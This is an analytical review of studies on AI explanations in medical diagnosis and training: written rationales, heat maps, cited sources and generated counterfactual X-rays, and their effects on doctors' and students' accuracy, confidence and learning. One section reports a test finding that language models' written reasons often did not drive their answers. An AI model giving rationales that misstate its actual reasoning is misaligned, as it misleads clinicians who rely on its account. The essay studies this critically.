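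### Confidence that tracked accuracy

Written explanations did seem to improve how well doctors' confidence matched their accuracy. With these explanations, more accurate doctors also tended to be more confident (correlation 0.49), whereas confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated without AI (0.08). The match improved even when the AI was wrong, while the other displays made it worse in those cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors were wary of the text and so thought harder about the case.

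This is closer to warranted confidence than the general rise in confidence in the first Heidelberg melanoma study. But a correlation doesn't fully test calibration, because it would stay the same if every doctor overstated her confidence by 30 points. The result also comes from a few dozen doctors, and the researchers compared several kinds of display, so another group should repeat it before hospitals rely on it.

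For lay people, the text had the opposite effect. When the AI was wrong, it weakened the link between confidence and accuracy.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of the participants made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The other half saw the AI's advice with the photograph, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. Columbia DBMI reports that people deferred more to the AI when its advice came first, and that this effect was particularly strong in physicians who saw written explanations.

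The preprint's figures are less decisive. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI came first, but chance could explain this. Among doctors given written explanations, it was 19.0 points higher, a difference of three or four people with about 19 doctors in each order. For both groups, final accuracy was about the same in either order, although Xu and colleagues report worse outcomes when the AI came first and its advice was wrong.

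Having doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, as Rosenbacke, Melhus and Mckee advise, is still a sensible precaution. It takes little effort, and a record of that diagnosis lets a hospital check later how often the AI changed a right answer to a wrong one. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which AI suggestions improved accuracy most when doctors saw them before forming a first idea. Both can be true, because a doctor who has not yet made up her mind is easier to help and to mislead.

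### Physicians given deliberate errors

Another trial tested whether training protects doctors from fluent but wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4. The researchers had inserted serious clinical errors into the advice for one randomly chosen group, while the other group received advice without errors.

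Physicians in the group whose advice contained errors had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. Using the advice was optional, and only about 70% of the physicians did. The scores include those who never read it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect.

The trial makes it harder to argue that doctors in general are immune to wrong explanations. But it compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may come from right advice helping one group, as in Prinster and Mahmood's experiment with chest X-rays. The researchers also didn't test the diagnoses without ChatGPT's explanations, so the wrong diagnoses alone could have caused the harm.

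### Answers with sources attached

The physicians in the August 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues worked in dermatology and answered most of the questions correctly on their own, so wrong advice could have spoiled a much larger share of their answers than of the primary care doctors' answers. Of their 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right after they saw the language model's answer and its sources, and 23 changed from right to wrong. Of the 46 physicians, 37 became more accurate and one became less accurate.

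The published counts also show how these changes were distributed.

| Physician's first answer and AI's answer | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician wrong, AI right | 171 | 110 |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

Wrong advice can account for only 17 of the 23 answers that physicians changed from right to wrong. In the other six cases, the physician abandoned a right answer that the AI had also given, perhaps by mistake or on second thoughts. The last row is more worrying, because no physician found the right answer when both physician and AI were wrong, even though the physicians had to read the cited passages and judge whether each one supported the AI's answer.

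The citations gave some indication of whether the AI was right. Three physicians judged whether any passage supported the AI's answer to each of 192 questions, and the researchers used the majority judgment. The AI was right in 92.9% of the supported cases and 65.8% of the others, so physicians had good reason to be more willing to accept an answer when a passage seemed to support it. But these figures imply that about 11 of the AI's 24 wrong answers also had apparent support, and physicians would not have caught those by checking the sources.

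No group saw the AI's answer without citations, so the study can't show whether the answer helped more with citations than without them. It also can't separate the AI's help from the benefit of thinking again. The researchers used only questions for which the system rated the material it found as sufficient, which were less than half of the original set. Citations would probably be less useful on the rest.

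### Results from older models

All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Spitzer and colleagues collected their data late in 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V from about the same time. Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers. They reported that the more advanced GPT-5 answered 92.7% of their benchmark questions correctly without any sources.

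Written explanations would help more on balance if the AI were more accurate. If lay people responded to explanations as they did in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but the AI were right 95% of the time instead of 83%, explanations would raise their accuracy by about 4.2 points more than a bare prediction, compared with 2.9 in the experiment. Each wrong explanation would do just as much harm, but there would be fewer of them.

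People may not respond in the same way, however. Someone who has seen the AI be right 50 times in a row has less reason to check the next answer, and a newer model may also give a more convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis. The experiments with older models show how persuasion can both raise and lower accuracy, but they are a poor guide to the size of either effect with the models doctors use now.

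### Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

An explanation in plain language looks like an account of how the model reached its diagnosis. If the account is faithful, removing a finding the model gives as a reason should usually change the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, published in September 2026, describes a test of this with six language models and 150 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing examinations.

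For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning, listed its key concepts and chose one of five answers. The researchers then deleted one concept from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as having driven it. They put the concept back, deleted the next one, and so on. The score for a question is

number of concepts whose removal changes the answer / number of concepts cited.

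One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, whose mother had taken lithium. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and chose the answer "low PTH", a hormone deficiency that often accompanies it. Its explanation cited the girl's facial features, but it gave the same answer after the researchers removed the small jaw and cleft palate from the question. When they removed the heart defect, it chose a different answer. Three of the five concepts in its explanation passed the test, for a score of 0.60.

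That result was unusually good, since only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer across all models and questions. The share was lower when the answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), and also lower when a model gave the same answer consistently. Two models typically gave the same answer to 81% of the questions, but only 8.8% of the concepts they cited as reasons were the same.

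The other 76.7% of the reasons may also have influenced the diagnoses. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever it finds at least two of three signs: fever, cough and haze on the X-ray. For a patient with all three, removing any one leaves two, so the diagnosis stays the same and the score is zero, although the model used every sign. For a patient with only fever and cough, removing either changes the diagnosis and the score is 100%. Clear cases therefore score lower than borderline ones. Since models are more often right about clear cases, this could explain why right answers seemed less faithful. The paper acknowledges that leftover clues can distort the score.

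Chance variation shifts the score in the opposite direction. When the researchers asked the same question ten times without removing anything, the models gave their usual answer about 88% of the time on average. Some answers would therefore have changed after a deletion even if the deleted concept had no effect, especially on questions where the model was unsure, which it also tends to get wrong. The worked example raises another doubt, because two of the three concepts that passed, DiGeorge syndrome and the hormone deficiency, are the model's conclusions rather than findings about the baby.

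The test is still useful to a doctor who discovers that one of the AI's stated reasons is false, because it indicates whether the AI would likely have given a different diagnosis without that reason. These models usually would not have. The AI may have had enough other evidence, or it may never have used that reason, and the text doesn't show which.

### What a doctor can learn from an unfaithful rationale

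A rationale can be useful to a doctor even if it does not describe how the AI reached its diagnosis. Suppose the AI calls a mole a melanoma and mentions an irregular border. The doctor can look at the mole herself. An irregular border is some evidence of melanoma, whether or not the AI used it, and if the border is smooth, she has one less reason to accept the diagnosis. In CheXplain's terms, she is using the text as a justification, not an explanation. The text may also draw her attention to a sign she had missed or a disease she had not considered.

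A doctor can't tell from a language model's written explanation whether the model relied on something improper. A model that had learned the asthma rule from the pneumonia data might write that a patient with asthma was at low risk because he was young and had normal blood pressure. Both of those facts could be true, so a doctor who checked them would find nothing wrong. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that unfaithful explanations do little to help verify a model's reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reading the reasoning let radiologists catch errors.

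Doctors also have to consider how the AI selected its reasons. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4V to give reasons for a particular diagnosis, an instruction that didn't call for signs of a different one. A model with enough medical knowledge can produce some argument for most diagnoses, so a convincing rationale is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right, and an unconvincing one is stronger evidence that it is wrong.

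In a study by Chanda and colleagues, three physicians rated the citations an AI gave for its answers to 192 questions. The AI was right 87.5% of the time overall. Its accuracy was about five points higher when a cited passage seemed to support the answer and about 22 points lower when none did, so missing support was the stronger evidence. Doctors in the study were good at treating missing support as a warning, but they gave too much weight to support when they found it.

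Developers could also ask the model for the evidence against its diagnosis. Radiologists given a differential diagnosis in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment still followed GPT-4's first choice most of the time when it was wrong, but the example that the researchers published contains no evidence against that choice. It gives reasons only against the four alternatives, which would have given a radiologist more reasons to accept the first choice, and it does not mention the melanoma that the patient actually had.

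## Teaching students to look beside the lesion

The experiments with heat maps, boxes and written rationales tested doctors while they could see the explanation. Dermatologists in Vienna instead studied thousands of heat maps to find out what information a network might be using that people missed, and then taught their findings to medical students in a lecture.

The lesson concerned actinic keratoses, patches of abnormal skin cells that develop after years of sun exposure and can turn into cancer. Most are red and scaly, but an uncommon kind is pigmented. *Pigmented Actinic Keratosis*, a case report and review, says this kind is often misdiagnosed and can mimic melanoma. Another review, *Spreading pigmented actinic keratosis*, says it can also look like harmless sun spots.

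In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) trained a network to sort pigmented skin lesions into seven categories. One category combined actinic keratoses with Bowen's disease, a closely related early cancer. They knew from earlier work that networks did better than experts in this category. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler call the network "much better" in *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, but give no figure.

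### Help while the AI is on the screen

Most of the study tested how the network could help people directly. The 302 participants came from 41 countries. Over half were qualified dermatologists, and most of the others were trainee dermatologists or general practitioners. Participants diagnosed images in sets of 28, first without help and then with one of four kinds of help.

Seeing the network's probability for each of the seven categories raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing how often earlier human raters had chosen each category also helped. A single probability that the lesion was malignant did not help, which is unsurprising because it doesn't show which of the seven diagnoses is right.

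Similar images with known diagnoses did not help either. The system showed the four closest matches from every category, and the rater had to work out the diagnosis from them. This took 16.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.6 seconds for the probabilities, and raters opened fewer of the images over time. Similar cases also did little for physicians in the chest X-ray experiments, although those experiments showed them alongside the AI's diagnosis instead of in place of it.

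The least experienced raters changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the probabilities, and the experts changed 14.7%. Experts gained 13.4 percentage points on images where they had been unsure and nothing where they had been confident. The researchers had no direct measure of confidence, so they counted an answer as confident if the rater gave it faster than their own average, though some of those images may just have been easy.

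Tschandl and colleagues then gave 155 raters some faulty advice by moving the highest probability from the correct diagnosis to a random wrong one. The median change in accuracy was a gain of 9.5% with sound advice and a loss of 6.3% with faulty advice. The faulty advice misled experts too. The researchers concluded that people who trust an AI enough to benefit from it will also do worse when it fails.

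The network's sound probabilities helped most with actinic keratoses, raising accuracy by 31.5 points, more than twice the average gain. People therefore had the most to learn from the network about these lesions. If they could learn what it had picked up on, they could use that knowledge without relying on the network to work properly.

### From heat maps to a clue

The researchers computed Grad-CAM heat maps for all of the roughly 10,000 training images. Using hand-drawn outlines of the lesions, they divided the average heat-map value in the surrounding skin by the average value inside the lesion. The ratio was 0.48 when the network predicted actinic keratosis and 0.32 when it predicted anything else. The lesion still mattered most, but the relative weight of the surrounding skin was 50% higher for actinic keratosis than for other predictions.

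Tschandl and colleagues proposed that the network had found sun damage in the skin around the lesion, though the ratio doesn't show this. Sunlight causes actinic keratoses, so the skin around them is damaged as well, whereas a mole may lie on undamaged skin. They also proposed that people overlook this clue because they concentrate on the lesion. They say the idea came partly from a paper that a reviewer recommended, and that Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, one of their favourite books, also helped.

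Three of the same researchers had published this clue two years earlier in their description of the image collection, *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018). They noted that the skin around these lesions usually shows severe sun damage, except when a papilloma virus has caused Bowen's disease. The heat maps drew their attention back to this fact and suggested that it could help people make the diagnosis.

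The maps are limited evidence of what the network used. Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, so a lesion with a blurred edge could raise the ratio even if the network didn't use the surrounding skin. The network might also have responded to something else in the background, such as the colour of the light. Tschandl and colleagues could have checked this by removing the sun damage from a photograph and running the network again. They don't report any such test, though DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays for the same purpose.

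### What the students learned

The researchers invited 650 fourth-year medical students who had not yet learned to detect skin cancer. 200 agreed to take part, and 189 answered more than half of the questions. The students heard a 30-minute introduction to examining skin lesions, then immediately diagnosed 25 images using an electronic voting system. The lecturer then told them to look for sun-damaged skin around actinic keratoses, and they repeated the test.

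The table shows the share of correct answers. The middle row is calculated from the other two and is approximate because some students skipped questions.

| Images | Before the clue | After the clue |
|---|---|---|
| 6 actinic keratoses | 32.5% | 47.3% |
| 19 other lesions | about 62% | about 63% |
| All 25 | 55.2% | 59.1% |

The average student recognised two of the six actinic keratoses before learning the clue and nearly three afterwards. Overall accuracy rose by 3.9 points, but actinic keratoses account for about 3.6 of those points (14.8 × 6/25), though Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler write that the lesson improved accuracy for pigmented lesions overall, not only for actinic keratoses.

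The study describes no control group, and the students saw the same images twice in one session. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because it should also have helped with the other 19 images, and scores on those barely changed.

A harder problem is that the lecturer had just talked about actinic keratoses, which may have made students quicker to choose that diagnosis whatever the skin looked like. They had got more than a third of the other images wrong the first time, so they could have changed many of those wrong answers to "actinic keratosis" without lowering their scores. To rule this out, the researchers could have given a second group an equally long but useless tip about actinic keratoses and tested both groups on new images.

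The test also included only six actinic keratoses. The confidence interval for the second score, 43.9% to 50.8%, is narrow because many students took the test. It doesn't reflect how much the result might change with six different lesions.

The students' gain of 14.8 points is about half of the 31.5 points that raters gained from the network's probabilities, though the two groups differed too much for a strict comparison. The students had no AI help in the second test, so their improvement can't have come from copying its answers, a common problem in studies of explanations.

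### Why a heat map alone would have taught less

A student given the heat maps instead of the lecture would have struggled to learn the same thing. For a typical actinic keratosis, she would see a patch of colour that was strongest on the lesion and spread onto the skin around it. She would have to know how far the colour normally spreads for moles and melanomas to realise that this was unusual. She would then have to guess what the network had found in the skin, without yet knowing enough dermatology to judge whether her guess made sense.

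Before the lecture, the researchers chose a diagnosis on which the network did better than people and compared the heat maps of thousands of images. They then proposed a medical reason for the difference that agreed with what dermatologists already knew about the disease. A lecturer then turned this explanation into an instruction that students could follow. The study did not test whether students could have learned the clue from the maps alone.

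### If the network had used a shortcut

The same procedure could have gone wrong if the network had relied on a shortcut. For example, it might have learned to recognise a yellowish tint in photographs from one clinic that supplied many of the actinic keratoses. It would still have done better than people on new images from that clinic, and the heat maps would still have highlighted the surrounding skin, because the tint would be visible there.

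The researchers might then have proposed sun damage anyway. They would have been wrong about the network, but the lesson would still have been sound, because sunlight causes actinic keratoses.

If the researchers had instead taught the students to look for a yellowish background, the students' scores might also have risen. The test images came from a collection in which about four in five images were from the same clinics in Vienna and Queensland that had supplied the training images. A tint that predicted the diagnosis in the training images would probably have predicted it in the test too, so better scores on such a test don't prove that a clue is medically sound. To catch this mistake, the researchers would have needed to notice that a tint has no connection with the disease, or to test the students on images from other clinics.

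The mistake would also have been hard to undo, because students who have learned a false clue may keep using it for years, even if the hospital withdraws the faulty network.

Even a sound clue works better in some places than in others. Tschandl and colleagues describe the Queensland patients as typically fair-skinned with chronic sun damage, so a harmless lesion there will often lie on damaged skin too. In an invented example, 24% of lesions are actinic keratoses, as in the students' test, and 95% of those have sun damage around them. If 30% of the other lesions do as well, the chance that a lesion on damaged skin is an actinic keratosis is

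(0.24 × 0.95) / (0.24 × 0.95 + 0.76 × 0.30) = 50%.

If 80% of the other lesions lie on damaged skin, as they might in Queensland, the chance is 27%, hardly more than before the doctor looked at the skin. Students would need to learn this limit along with the clue.

### A cancer feature that pathologists learned from a model

Sun damage was already in the medical literature, but a project on bowel cancer taught pathologists a feature that its researchers had found through a model.

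*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to predict from microscope slides how likely patients were to die of colorectal cancer. The researchers did not specify which features it should use. Known risk factors, such as the tumour's grade and how far it had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in its scores. In *Learning from deep learning*, Wulczyn and Liu (2023) report that common explanation techniques "did not provide clear insights" into the rest.

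The researchers used another network to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups by appearance. The amount of each group in a patient's slides explained 73% of the variation in the model's risk scores in one set of patients and 80% in another. The group with by far the highest average risk score showed clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells close to fat. The researchers called it the *tumour adipose feature*.

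Three pathologists described the ten groups that best accounted for the scores, and their descriptions also helped to show which groups were worth teaching. One group linked to lower predicted risk consisted of out-of-focus areas. Blur has nothing to do with survival, so the model may have learned a shortcut. But those areas also contained mostly low-grade tumour, which could explain the lower risk.

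Wulczyn and colleagues checked whether the fat was only a sign of tumour depth, which pathologists already record. A tumour that has grown through the bowel wall is more likely to reach fat, and deeper tumours are more dangerous. Among tumours in the same depth category, the feature was still associated with worse survival. The researchers also asked two pathologists and three people who were not pathologists to look for it in 200 patches. The pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the others were right 90.0% to 95.5% of the time.

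Recognising a feature in a small patch is easier than scoring a whole case. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) had two pathologists study example patches and discuss some practice cases. The pathologists then used ordinary microscopes, without AI, to score slides from 258 patients at an Italian hospital. They did not know the patients' outcomes.

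They gave the same score, out of four possible, in 72% of cases. They agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90% of cases, with a *kappa* of 0.69. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 for a sign that pathologists already look for on the same kind of slide, tumour cells in blood or lymph vessels.

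The table gives *hazard ratios*, which compare the death rate of patients with a feature to that of patients without it, adjusted for cancer stage. A ratio of 2 means twice the death rate. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Extent of the feature | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One area | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several areas | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
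| Widespread | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

L'Imperio and colleagues say the association depends on how much of the feature is present, but in their table the risk was higher only when the feature was widespread. Their main planned analysis combined "several areas" with "widespread" and gave hazard ratios of 1.55 for death from any cause (1.07 to 2.25) and 1.86 for death from the cancer (0.95 to 3.62). The second result could be due to chance, partly because only 36 patients were recorded as dying from the cancer.

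The study shows that pathologists can learn the feature and that their scores help predict survival. It did not test whether doctors who know the scores choose better treatment.

Meanwhile, other pathologists had described a similar sign without AI. They looked for tumour cells in direct contact with fat, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation between them. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared this sign with the model's feature. They found direct contact in all 25 of the patches most typical of the model's feature, in about two-thirds of all the patches they reviewed from the original study, and in none of the 125 comparison patches.

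Later evidence supports direct contact between tumour cells and fat cells as a warning sign. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, an analysis of more than 4,000 patients, found this contact more often in tumours that deep learning had rated high-risk. A meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, links the contact to worse outcomes, though all the studies it included were retrospective.

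Reitsam and colleagues also examined 138 cancers in which tumour cells were not in direct contact with fat. About a third had the model's feature, and those patients did not fare significantly worse than the rest, though the group was small enough that the analysis could have missed a real difference. But if only contact matters, pathologists who learned to look for tumour cells near fat learned a rule that was slightly too broad.

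## Whether trainees keep what they learn from AI explanations

The Vienna lesson about sun damage took a lot of preparation, because researchers first had to work out what the network had learned and put it into words. Letting trainees practise on images with the AI and its explanations on the screen would be much easier, and several groups have tested whether it works.

Testing whether trainees have learned from an AI means having them read new images without it, but researchers sometimes treat better scores with its help as evidence of learning. Shaw, Henning and Webster (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, summarise a study by Rudie and colleagues in which trainees diagnosed 55% of MRI cases correctly with a neural network's help and 30% without it. Specialists did not improve with the network, and Shaw and colleagues infer from this that the network has educational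 value. But the results show only that trainees needed more help than specialists did, which could be true even if the trainees learned nothing from the network.

To measure learning, researchers have to test everyone without the AI before and after the practice, and subtract whatever improvement a control group makes:

learning due to the AI = (after − before) with AI practice − (after − before) in the control group.

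### Practising on hip fractures with heat maps

In *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students’ interpretation of hip fracture*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a network called HipGuide on 3,605 pelvic X-rays. On 100 new X-rays, half of them with a fracture, it was right 91% of the time, and its Grad-CAM heat maps marked 95.9% of the fracture sites. HipGuide showed a heat map only when it had diagnosed a fracture, so students could tell its diagnosis from whether a map appeared.

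Thirty fifth-year medical students completed the trial. Each first read 100 X-rays without help, and then a coin toss assigned them to one of two groups. A week later, the 15 students in the AI group read another 100 X-rays with the heat maps beside them, and a week after that they read a further 100 without help. The 15 controls had no session in the middle week and took their second test two weeks after the first.

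| Group | First test, no AI | Practice with heat maps | Final test, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI practice | 75.7% | 88.9% | 84.9% |
| Control | 75.9% | none | 78.7% |

With the heat maps, the students improved by 13.1 percentage points, and a week later they had kept 9.2 points of that gain. The controls gained 2.8 points, a difference of 6.4 points in favor of the AI practice (*P* = 0.042). The 95% interval for this difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.3 to 12.5 points, so the benefit could be large or negligible.

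Weak students in the AI group gained the most. The correlation between first score and later gain was −0.83, and a student who started ten points below the average gained about five points more than the average student. Among the controls the correlation was almost zero (−0.02), which suggests that the pattern in the AI group was not just luck. A student who happens to do badly on one test will usually do better on the next, but this should have affected both groups equally. Weak students may also have gained more because stronger students had less room to improve.

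The trial doesn't show that the students learned from the heat maps themselves. The AI group read 300 X-rays and the controls read 200. If reading another 100 X-rays had raised the controls' scores by another 2.8 points, the advantage of the AI practice would have shrunk to 3.6 points, which a trial of this size could not distinguish from chance. The students could also see from the maps which X-rays HipGuide had classified as fractured, so a group that practised with only the words "fracture" or "no fracture" might have learned just as much.

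### Separating the explanation from the rest of the course

In a 2026 trial in *BMC Medical Education*, An, Leng and Liu tried to isolate the effect of explanations on 60 postgraduate medical imaging students. In one part, they compared an AI-based course with traditional teaching over 8 to 12 weeks. The AI course raised diagnostic accuracy by 5.8% and the AUC by 0.072, and the students found the work less demanding.

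The other part was a *factorial experiment*, which varies two things at once. One was "explainable guidance" and the other was "adaptive scheduling", in which the software adjusts the programme to the student. Students could have both, either one or neither:

| | Fixed schedule | Adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | neither | scheduling only |
| Explainable guidance | guidance only | both |

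The difference between the rows shows the effect of the guidance, because each row has the same schedules. Guidance and scheduling each raised the AUC by about 0.05, and combining them added a small extra gain.

This is the most direct evidence that explanations can make a separate contribution to a course, but it is evidence of learning only if the students took the tests without the guidance. The effect sizes are also uncertain. Guidance and scheduling together should raise the AUC by at least 0.10, more than the 0.072 that the whole AI course achieved. The two estimates come from different comparisons, so they don't have to match, but 60 students is a small number to divide among four combinations.

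Other trials have compared AI practice with human teaching. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Afterwards, residents who had studied alone scored 38 out of 100, those who had practised with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52, and those taught face to face by an expert scored 54.

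Li and colleagues conclude that an AI training aid can approach the effectiveness of expert teaching. The aid clearly worked better than studying alone. But if each group had four residents, the study can't establish that the aid comes close to expert teaching, because the 95% interval for the two-point gap between them runs from about 13 points in the expert's favour to 9 in the AI's. The residents also received the AI's diagnoses, so the result can't show what an explanation would add to a diagnosis.

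### Residents who lost the benefit with the aid

*Learning from the machine* reports a less encouraging result from eight radiology residents, who checked 500 chest X-rays for five abnormalities: collapsed lungs, fluid around the lungs, shadowing in the air sacs, lung nodules, and masses in the middle of the chest. The residents read the first 150 X-rays without help, and the researchers then divided them into two groups of similar skill and experience. One group read the next 200 with computer-aided detection, software that looks for possible abnormalities, while the other read the same 200 without it. Both groups then read the final 150 without the software.

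The table shows their *sensitivity*, the share of the abnormalities present that they found, along with their accuracy.

| | Aided group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity during practice | 53% | 43% |
| Accuracy during practice | 86% | 81% |
| Sensitivity afterwards, no aid | 44% | 46% |
| Accuracy afterwards, no aid | 80% | 80% |

The residents who used the software did better than the controls while they had it, but not afterwards. This was a fairer comparison than the hip-fracture trial because both groups practised on the same images. With only four residents in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit. A rough calculation that treats every reading as independent puts the lasting effect on sensitivity between −6 and +4 points. The true range is wider because readings by the same resident are related, but there is no sign that the residents kept much of their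 ten-point advantage with the software.

In a trial by Dao and colleagues, summarised by Shaw and colleagues, medical students took one test with an AI system that interprets chest X-rays and a second without it. Neither they nor a control group improved significantly. The students liked the software and thought it would be good for education, so their opinions alone would have suggested that the teaching had worked.

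### Why the hip-fracture students may have learned more

The residents practised on 200 X-rays with AI and the hip-fracture students on 100, so the number of images can't explain why the students learned more. The number of extra abnormalities of each kind that the AI helped trainees find may matter more. In the hip-fracture trial, sensitivity rose from 77% on the first test to 95% with the heat maps. Half of the 100 practice X-rays showed a fracture, so the average student recognised about nine fractures that she would otherwise have missed. Each resident who used the software found about 20 more abnormalities than a control did, but these were of five kinds, with about four of each.

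Chest abnormalities are also harder to learn from a few examples than hip fractures are. Pneumonia can appear almost anywhere in the lungs and resemble several other diseases, whereas a hip fracture is always in roughly the same place, and a student can compare one hip with the other.

The students may also have found it easier than the residents to learn from their mistakes. HipGuide was right so often that it worked almost like an answer key. If a student saw no fracture but the heat map marked the neck of the thigh bone, she could look again and would usually find something she had missed. The residents used their software as a *second reader*, consulting it after they had read the X-ray themselves. Even with it, they missed nearly half of the abnormalities. When they disagreed with the software, they couldn't learn from the disagreement until they knew which reading was correct.

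Practice without answers did little for the control residents either. Their accuracy was 81% on the 200 practice X-rays and 80% on the last 150. This makes it less likely that the hip-fracture students improved just because they had read more images, though a fifth-year student may benefit more from extra practice than a resident.

These trials differed in too many ways to tell which differences mattered. Researchers could find out by using the same AI to teach one group a single finding and another group five, and giving the correct answers to only some trainees in each group.

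### Showing the same patient with a different disease

Heat maps show a student where to look, but not how that area would look if the patient were healthy. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to show this. It takes a real X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, for example, and redraws it as it might look if the patient were healthy or had a *pleural effusion*, a build-up of fluid around the lung. The bones and the shape of the chest should stay the same, so the student can see which changes are due to the disease.

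The 42 participants, 26 medical students and 16 doctors, worked through 18 sets of images. Each set contained a real X-ray and two generated versions of it, and participants had to pick the version that showed a particular condition. Average accuracy rose by 6.8% from the first half of the sets to the second (*P* = 0.04), while confidence stayed the same.

This is weak evidence of learning because there was no control group and nobody tested the participants on ordinary X-rays afterwards. They may have become better at comparing generated images without becoming better at diagnosis. Generated images can also contain misleading differences, as when the networks in DeGrave and colleagues' audit changed the side markers along with the lungs. A student could therefore learn to recognise pneumonia from an artefact left by the generator.

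The way Mohr and colleagues measured accuracy adds another doubt. Participants answered by moving a slider between the two images, and their score was higher the closer they put it to the correct one. Suppose a participant chooses the correct side in 12 of 18 sets. If she always moves the slider to 70 on the side she prefers, her average score is

(12 × 70 + 6 × 30) / 18 ≈ 57.

If she makes the same choices but moves the slider to 90, her score is

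(12 × 90 + 6 × 10) / 18 ≈ 63.

Her score has risen by almost seven points, although she made no more correct choices than before. The participants' stable confidence ratings count somewhat against this explanation, but the number of correct choices in each half would have measured their learning better.

Participants also received no feedback on their answers. Mohr and colleagues recommend adding it, for example by naming the signs that distinguish pneumonia from pleural effusion. Pneumonia often causes patchy cloudiness in the lung tissue, while the fluid of a pleural effusion collects at the bottom of the chest and blunts the sharp angle between the ribs and the diaphragm. A student who has just confused the two could then go back to the pair of images and look for these signs.

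### Correct and misleading written explanations

The earlier experiments with written explanations mostly tested people who could already make some of the diagnoses. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 medical students who had finished their basic courses but not yet begun their main hospital placements. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. One group saw no explanations, another saw correct explanations written by AI, and a third saw plausible-sounding explanations that led to a wrong answer. Many of the misleading explanations started from true statements.

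According to the news report *Study* (Solan, 2026), each group had 37 students and the explanations were similar in length and format.

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence, on a 3-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that were the one the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

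The misleading explanations lowered accuracy, and the correct ones did not raise it significantly. Both raised confidence by about the same amount, even when the student's answer was wrong. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Those who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so their confidence would not have helped them decide which answers to check.

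Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm novices more than correct ones help them. But the questions were very hard for these students. Licensing questions usually have five options, so a student who guessed would get about 20% right and choose any particular wrong option in a quarter of their errors. The students without explanations did almost exactly as well as if they had guessed, scoring 21% and choosing the promoted wrong option in 25% of their errors.

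It is therefore surprising that correct explanations helped so little. The misleading explanations led students to the promoted answer about 64% of the time (0.70 × 0.91), compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. If the correct explanations had pointed to the right answer as plainly, students who were guessing should have followed them about as often. They chose it only 23% of the time, so I suspect the correct explanations pointed to an answer less clearly. The experiment is good evidence that false explanations can mislead novices, but weaker evidence that true ones can't help them.

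Some explanations were also much more persuasive than others. On the questions with the most persuasive explanations, 82% of the students who saw a misleading explanation chose the answer it supported, compared with 18% of the students who saw no explanation. On the questions with less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%.

The students could see the explanations while they answered, and the reported results do not include a later test without them. The trial therefore measured performance with the explanations available, and it is unclear how much of the false information the students would have remembered a week later.

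An editorial in the same journal, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026), compares this trial with a survey by Xin and colleagues of 372 senior medical students. Those students used AI for 12 months during hospital placements, supervised by experienced clinicians. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported understanding AI better, and these students in turn reported more critical thinking.

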